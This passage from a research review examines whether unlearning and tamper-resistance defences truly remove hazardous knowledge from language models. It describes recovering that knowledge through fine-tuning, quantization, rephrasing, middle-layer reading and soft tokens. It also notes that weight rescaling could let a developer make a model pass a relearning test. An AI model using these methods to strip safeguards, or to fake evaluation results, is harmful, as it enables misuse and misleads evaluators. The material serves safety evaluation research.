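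But gradient ascent had broken the model. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell by a relative 55%, to about the level of guessing, and accuracy on related harmless subjects fell by 57%. The model also became far worse at predicting ordinary text. Models treated with ATU, RSV and Obliviate also regained nothing, because those methods had barely changed them and there was nothing to recover.

Even among the working models, the size of the recovery depends on how much accuracy each had lost. DPO had lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by only 9% of its original value, compared with 48% for RMU, so the DPO model had much less to regain. A useful relearning test therefore has to report both general ability and accuracy on the unwanted knowledge before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining.

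Despite these results, the collapsed models may still have contained the hazardous knowledge, because a broken model may need more retraining before it can express anything it knows. Deeb and Roger often recovered unlearned facts even when they used no retain loss, which usually damages the model severely. The two experiments used different data and amounts of training, but they suggest that longer retraining would remove some of the collapsed models' resistance.

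TRIAGE can't show whether removed capabilities return after brief retraining, because it measures where a model changed, not whether knowledge is gone. Its results also vary between models. For example, RMU left hardly any trace on Qwen3-32B.

### Tampering with 21 open-weight models

*TamperBench* applies a related test to refusals in 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models had added defences against tampering. The researchers modified each model in nine ways, including training on harmful examples, training on harmless data and interfering with the model's internal states. For each model and method, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful.

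A result counted only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by no more than 10% of its original value. Without this limit, some models seemed very harmful when they were mostly broken. Qwen3-8B's accuracy, for example, fell from 59% to 18%. Collapse can thus mislead evaluators by making an unlearned model look safe or a tampered one look dangerous.

The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. With the limit in place, every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. Ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In smaller experiments, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.93, so the larger models were no more resistant to tampering.

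The defended models did little better. TAR lowered the worst score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro even before tampering, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of that drop came from the model ignoring the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

The researchers also applied seven defences themselves. With four of them, average harmfulness after malicious tampering was within 0.04 of an undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. One of the four was SDD, which is meant to make harmful retraining ruin the model. Under the 10% limit, the attacked models kept nearly all their general ability, so SDD evidently failed to do this.

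Defences helped against much weaker tampering, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. A defence called Booster, tuned for this situation, reduced harmfulness on Qwen3-8B to 0.07, compared with 0.56 for the undefended model. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, the reduction was only from 0.56 to 0.41. After full-strength harmful fine-tuning, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher with every tuned defence.

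Developers often report that their defences against retraining withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps at best. A defence's designer has less reason than an outsider to keep searching for the settings that break it.

*TamperBench* measures how readily models answer harmful requests, so it provides little evidence about whether unlearning removes knowledge. A model that lacked the relevant knowledge of biology might comply and still give a useless answer. *TamperBench* says that the same tools could test models without dangerous knowledge, but leaves this to future work.

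### How much easy recovery matters

Defenders of unlearning can reply that most of these tests assume access to the weights. Łucki and colleagues acknowledge that RMU's designers assumed an attacker who could only prompt the model. If a company keeps the weights private and doesn't offer fine-tuning, its customers can't retrain the model, so leaving in knowledge that only retraining can reveal may be safe enough.

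This defence of RMU is fair in the setting for which Li and colleagues proposed it, but weaker for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. Yoon and colleagues note that such a company could reject training data on a forbidden topic, but would have trouble spotting harmless data that merely has the same form as the forgotten material. Knowledge left in the weights may also come out without retraining. Zhang, Qian and colleagues recovered many lost answers just by changing the prompt.

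Another reply is that safeguards can be worthwhile even if a determined expert can defeat them. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may require only making dangerous information hard enough to reach, which is a less strict standard than removing it completely. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that many users lack the skill or motivation to remove safeguards from open-weight models. Even running and retraining the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

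But an attacker's costs depend on both the model and the safeguard. If training on ten harmless examples can reverse the unlearning, the safeguard adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. Tse and colleagues also warn that only one skilled group has to remove a safeguard. That group can publish the modified model for people with no expertise to download. A modest added expense may still prevent accidents and casual misuse, which probably involve far more users than serious attacks do.

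Newer methods are more promising. Retraining on other facts restored much less biology knowledge after CIR than after RMU, and distilling an unlearned model into a fresh network slowed relearning in small experiments. The most damaging tests have mainly examined RMU and gradient ascent, so their failures don't prove that every method must fail.

Nobody has put the newer methods through the full range of tests that revealed weaknesses in the older ones. A convincing test would retrain the model for a long time on harmless text, other hazardous facts and the forgotten material itself, and measure its general ability throughout. Ideally, it would also include a comparison model trained on data filtered to exclude the hazardous material.

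### How expert reviews judge the evidence

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues write that unlearning can make models substantially safer, but with the loss of some beneficial uses. They say it has been difficult so far to make unlearning robust, and that current methods can affect other capabilities in unintended ways. They also describe a key gap in the evidence about how well protections against misuse of open-weight models work in practice.

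*Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering harmful material out of the training data can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as adding defences after training. But filtering is expensive and prone to errors, and it seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

Tse and colleagues say more bluntly in their framework that unlearning hides hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models. The claim is notable because Z.AI would benefit from a cheap way to make its releases safe. But it isn't independent confirmation, because it relies on Łucki and colleagues' results, including the one with ten examples. Those results cover RMU, NPO and refusal training on one model, which is a narrow basis for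 a claim about unlearning in general.

Tse and colleagues call data filtering one of the most durable defences, but not a complete one. A capable model can use dangerous information from its prompt or a search tool, even if it never learned that information in training. The same problem would limit even perfect unlearning. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of protection, including staged release and access restricted to approved researchers.

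They also recommend that developers judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could fine-tune it to do, not by how it behaves on release. A low WMDP score after unlearning would count for little unless it stayed low after realistic retraining. Developers would also have to set stricter capability limits for open-weight models than for models they keep on their own servers.

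## Whether traces remain inside the model, and whether their absence is enough

Relearning tests retrain a model to find out what knowledge remains in it. Researchers can also look for leftover knowledge without retraining, by examining the model's internal states or rounding its weights. They have found traces after many kinds of unlearning. But a model with no traces could still learn the dangerous material quickly.

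### What a probe can and can't show

To build a probe, researchers run questions through the model, each paired with a right or wrong answer, and record the hidden state $h$ at one layer. They then train a small classifier to tell the right pairs from the wrong ones. A linear probe estimates the probability that a pair is right as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, so the model itself doesn't change. The researchers then test the probe on new questions.

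If the probe does better than guessing, the hidden states contain something that separates right answers from wrong ones. The model may still never use that information, and no prompt may bring it out. If the probe fails, the information may be at another layer, or in a form that only a more complex classifier could read. For any probe,

$$I(Y;Z) \ge H(Y) - \text{CE}$$

where $Y$ is the correct label, $Z$ is the hidden state, $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the state, and CE is the probe's expected loss on new examples. With two equally common labels, $H(Y)$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats (a unit of information). A probe with a loss of 0.50 therefore shows that the state holds at least 0.19 nats. A probe with a loss of 0.69 shows nothing either way. To prove that the information is gone, researchers would have to rule out every possible probe.

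A probe can also succeed by learning the task from its own labelled training examples, even if the model never learned it, because hidden states carry traces of the input text. In the paper with their one-parameter model of training order, Rosati and colleagues taught BERT-Tiny to sort news articles, then scrambled its internal states for world news and business news. Before the scrambling, a probe on the last layer found about 0.457 nats of information about which of the two topics an article belonged to. Afterwards it found 0.115 nats, less than the 0.140 nats that the same kind of probe found in a network with random weights.

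The random network had learned nothing, so its probe must have learned from the words in the articles. The 0.115 nats left after unlearning are therefore not evidence of surviving knowledge, though they would look like it without this comparison. The same problem affects the probes that still worked after random-label training, because a probe that learns the task from its own examples would do equally well before and after. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays are less prone to this problem, since training a probe on some people's birthdays can't teach it anyone else's.

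### Deleted facts in the middle layers

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, avoided this problem by using a method that needs no trained classifier. A language model multiplies its final hidden state by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every possible next token. The logit lens, a standard tool for studying models, applies the same matrix to an earlier layer $\ell$:

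$$D^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\left(W h^{(\ell)}\right)$$

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which show what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

Patil and colleagues used ROME, a method that edits one layer's weights to change a single fact, to make GPT-J answer "dummy" where it had previously answered correctly. They tested 587 facts with one-token answers. They counted an attack as successful if the true answer was among 20 candidates, because someone looking for a password or phone number can often try several. Reading the middle layers recovered 38% of the deleted facts, and 18% when only one candidate was allowed. In another test, with a method that spreads its edits over several layers, the recovery rate reached 89%.

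They then tried edits with other aims. The table shows the share of facts recovered from the middle layers, using the better of two ways of reading them, and the share recovered by rephrasing the question:

| Aim of the edit | Middle layers | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "dummy" | 38% | 29% |
| Make the true answer less likely | 25% | 23% |
| Keep the true answer out of the top candidates at chosen layers | 20% | 28% |
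| Make chosen layers as uncertain as possible | 2% | 28% |

The last edit left almost nothing readable in the middle layers, but rephrasing the prompt still recovered more than a quarter of the facts. Failing to recover a fact with one wording is therefore poor evidence that it is gone. The third edit cut the success rate of the reading method it was designed to block to 4%, but a slightly different method still recovered 20%, so its protection was also narrower than it first appeared.

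*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examines "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama-2-7B-chat that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter novels. The model's score on its designers' test, which measured how often its text revealed familiarity with the books, had fallen by 77%. Lynch and colleagues added tests in other languages, jailbreaks, hints in the prompt, brief retraining, trivia questions and probes. They also compared the model with one that was only told to act ignorant, and checked whether unlearning had damaged knowledge of related subjects. The unlearned model did better than the original on short-answer trivia.

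Lynch and colleagues trained probes at every layer on trivia questions with two options. When the wrong option was easy to rule out, the probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original. With harder options, there was a small gap. The probes were also more accurate than the original model's answers, which they took as a sign of hidden knowledge. But the easy wrong options had less to do with Harry Potter, so a probe might have learned to choose whatever sounded most like the books. Probes trained without labels, which are less open to this objection, gave similar results on the easy questions but were unreliable on the hard ones. The trivia scores are better evidence that the model still knew the books.

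These early studies each examined one model or a few editing methods. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 19 unlearning methods, mainly on personal details from Enron employees' emails. They measured how similar the internal states of the original and unlearned models were at each layer. Most methods mainly changed the final layers and left the middle ones largely as they were. This measure could miss a small change that removed one email address, so it doesn't show on its own that the details survived. However, fine-tuning the models did bring details back. A method that changed several layers at once did better, but fine-tuning still recovered 30% of the details.

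Chen and colleagues also found that unlearning some people's details made the model forget other people's. The amount it forgot correlated strongly with how similar the gradients were for the two sets of details (0.73), and less with how similar the model's internal states were (0.36). It had almost no correlation with who had emailed whom (−0.04). This is what interference would produce, and developers therefore can't predict the side effects of unlearning just from which facts are related.

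### Knowledge that returns when weights are rounded

People often store a model's weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. This is called quantization, and it rounds each weight to the nearest point on a grid. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that quantization can bring back much of what a model seemed to have forgotten. In one example, retention of the forgotten knowledge rose to about 89%.

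The explanation is that unlearning often changes the weights very little, because developers want to preserve other skills. If grid points are a distance $\Delta$ apart and unlearning moves a weight by a smaller distance $\delta$, the chance that the old and new values round to different points is roughly

$$\frac{|\delta|}{\Delta}$$

If the rounded values are spaced 0.1 apart and unlearning moves each weight by 0.005, only about 5% of the weights round differently. The rounded model is then nearly identical to a rounded copy of the original, and that copy still has most of the knowledge.

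Recovering knowledge by rounding the weights is stronger evidence of suppression than most probes or relearning tests can provide. Rounding uses no new data, so any knowledge it recovers must already have been in the unlearned weights. An ordinary user could also round the weights and undo the safeguard by accident. Larger weight changes during unlearning would be more likely to survive rounding, but also more likely to damage other skills.

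An unlearning method that withstands one kind of attack may not withstand another. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared methods under retraining, quantization and jailbreaks. Methods like NPO generally resisted retraining on related material better than methods like RMU, which better resisted fine-tuning on unrelated data.

### Inputs that supply the answer

Some auditors search for hidden knowledge by optimising the model's input. They add vectors called soft tokens to the prompt and adjust them until the model produces the text it was meant to forget. The vectors don't have to match any real words.

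*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested these attacks on models trained on TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, and on models that had never seen it. About three soft tokens were enough to make every model produce the target text, and statistical tests found no clear difference in how many tokens the models needed.

The optimisation uses the target text, so it can write the answer into the input. One soft token for a model like Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 adjustable numbers, which is plenty to encode a sentence. A successful attack of this kind therefore doesn't show that unlearning failed. An auditor could avoid the problem by optimising the vectors on some questions and testing them on others, although the vectors might then encode a general trick for answering the test.

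### A model that never learned the material

Probes can't prove that knowledge is absent from a model, but a developer can come close to ensuring its absence by filtering the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this for hazardous biology with several models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a classifier to review the flagged documents in the final stage and removed only 5.0% there. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

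They also found that always choosing the longest option scored 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so good scores didn't require any knowledge of biology. They used two stricter tests. One excluded questions that three other models could all answer correctly from the options alone, which left 868. The other used 1,076 questions and scored each option separately, so the model couldn't compare them. On this second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities showed no clear decline.

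The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 biology papers for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning much better than models protected by circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts the internal states for hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly defeated circuit breaking but didn't raise the filtered models' biology scores.

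Another result shows how easily a test can mislead. O'Brien and colleagues optimised changes to the models' internal states on 32 questions and tested them on others. The changes were surprisingly effective at raising the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but not their scores when each answer was presented on its own. The researchers suspect that the models had learned a general trick for multiple-choice questions.

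They also tried deliberate interference by adding papers rewritten to contain false biology to the training data. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The false papers may have made the models more familiar with the subject without giving them consistent false beliefs.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, because anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think good training data may be harder to get than compute. The WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to collect.

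### No information, but recovery in one step

A model with no information about a harmful task can still learn it quickly. Rosati and colleagues showed this with a model that has a single weight $a$. Each input $X$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the harmful task is to output $X$. The model outputs $aX$, and the developer releases it with $a = 0$.

Its output is always zero, which reveals nothing about the right answer. The weight never trained on the harmful task, so it holds no information about the harmful data either. But the loss on any harmful example is

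$$\tfrac{1}{2}(aX - X)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

because $X^2$ is always 1. The gradient at $a = 0$ is −1, so one step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1, and the model does the task perfectly.

Here the input already contains the answer, so the model only has to start using it. Similarly, a model with a lot of general biology knowledge might need little training to apply it to a dangerous question.

A second example shows that models with the same output can learn at very different speeds. Suppose the output is $abX$. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the output is zero, and one step of size 1 again solves the task. With both weights at zero, the output is also zero, but both gradients are too, so gradient descent never changes the weights. This shows that information alone can't determine how long relearning will take, but it isn't real protection, because anyone free to change the weights could move one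 of them away from zero.

The BERT-Tiny experiment shows a similar mismatch in a trained network. The probe found slightly more information in the random network than in the unlearned one, but the unlearned network learned the task in about 252 updates, while the random one needed more than 1,000.

### Does rescaling erase the benefit of filtering?

Many networks have weights that a developer can rescale without changing any output. In the model $abX$, dividing $a$ by ten and multiplying $b$ by ten leaves the product $ab$ the same but changes the gradients. If $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 moves the product from 0 to 0.01, whereas if $b = 10$ it moves the product to 1.

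Transformers have a similar symmetry in their attention layers. Rosati and colleagues used it on O'Brien and colleagues' strictly filtered model and on the unfiltered one. They fine-tuned both on 1,173 biology questions from WMDP for 293 updates and kept another 100 questions for testing. These are the averages over three runs:

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
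|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling removed the filtered model's apparent resistance on the training questions. It also made the unfiltered model look resistant, although that model had trained on all the hazardous text and rescaling had not changed its outputs before fine-tuning. In BERT-Tiny, a similar rescaling cut the number of updates needed to relearn an unlearned task from 280 to 25 in a single run.

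Slow relearning alone does not show that knowledge is missing. A developer could make an unlearned model pass a short relearning test just by rescaling its weights, and an attacker could reverse the change with almost no effort. Evaluators therefore need to look for the version of the model that learns fastest.

Rosati and colleagues go further in their introduction, where they call the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured an artifact of how the weights were scaled. The experiment doesn't establish this. The rescaled filtered model still scored six points lower than the unfiltered one on new questions, which test recovered knowledge better than questions the model was just trained on. With 100 questions and three runs, that gap could be chance or a real benefit of filtering.

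The comparison also favours the filtered model, because the researchers never rescaled the unfiltered one to learn faster. By their own argument, a fair test would compare both at their fastest. All the runs used the same learning rate, and tuning it for each model might have changed the gaps.

The two studies also retrained the models differently. O'Brien and colleagues used millions of tokens of scientific text, while Rosati and colleagues used a short round of training on test questions. The rescaling result shows that the earlier resistance might depend on how the weights were scaled, but it doesn't show how a rescaled model would do in the longer test. Rescaling also doesn't change the benefit that filtering provides before any retraining, because a rescaled model gives exactly the same answers as before. In their discussion, Rosati and colleagues make the narrower claim that removing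 information can be useful but can't by itself guarantee slow relearning.

### Working out or looking up what is missing

A model can also regain a dangerous ability without any change to its weights. Barez and colleagues warn that it might recombine harmless knowledge, for instance by using ordinary chemistry to find another way to make a dangerous substance. Removing more of the underlying knowledge can create a different risk, because a model that has lost its knowledge of security flaws may fail to detect or avoid them in the code it writes.

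*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses an example about animals to show why removing a concept from a model may not be enough. Suppose a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer then removes the concept of a tiger completely. The model still understands "cat", "big" and "striped", so a user can define a tiger in the prompt and ask questions about it. The developer could prevent this by removing those simpler concepts too, but then the model could no longer reason about zebras.

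Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter requests and answers. They argue this without experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues tested the same idea. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

Circuit breaking stopped the models from using an abstract in the prompt, even though it contained the answer. Suppression can therefore block the use of information supplied in the prompt, which removal can't. Ren and colleagues suggest that suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge, but users of an open-weight model can undo it by retraining. When O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with abstracts in the prompt, all of their defences failed, including filtering combined with circuit breaking.

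The ability to use supplied information can be an advantage in a closed model, because a company could train the model without hazardous knowledge and give only approved researchers access to a database that contains it. For an open-weight model, the danger depends partly on what the user can already find. Someone with the right paper could read it without a model, so the model adds most when it can explain the paper or combine it with other work. The test with abstracts measured only whether models could find an answer in a short passage, which is much easier than using a set of papers to carry out a dangerous project.
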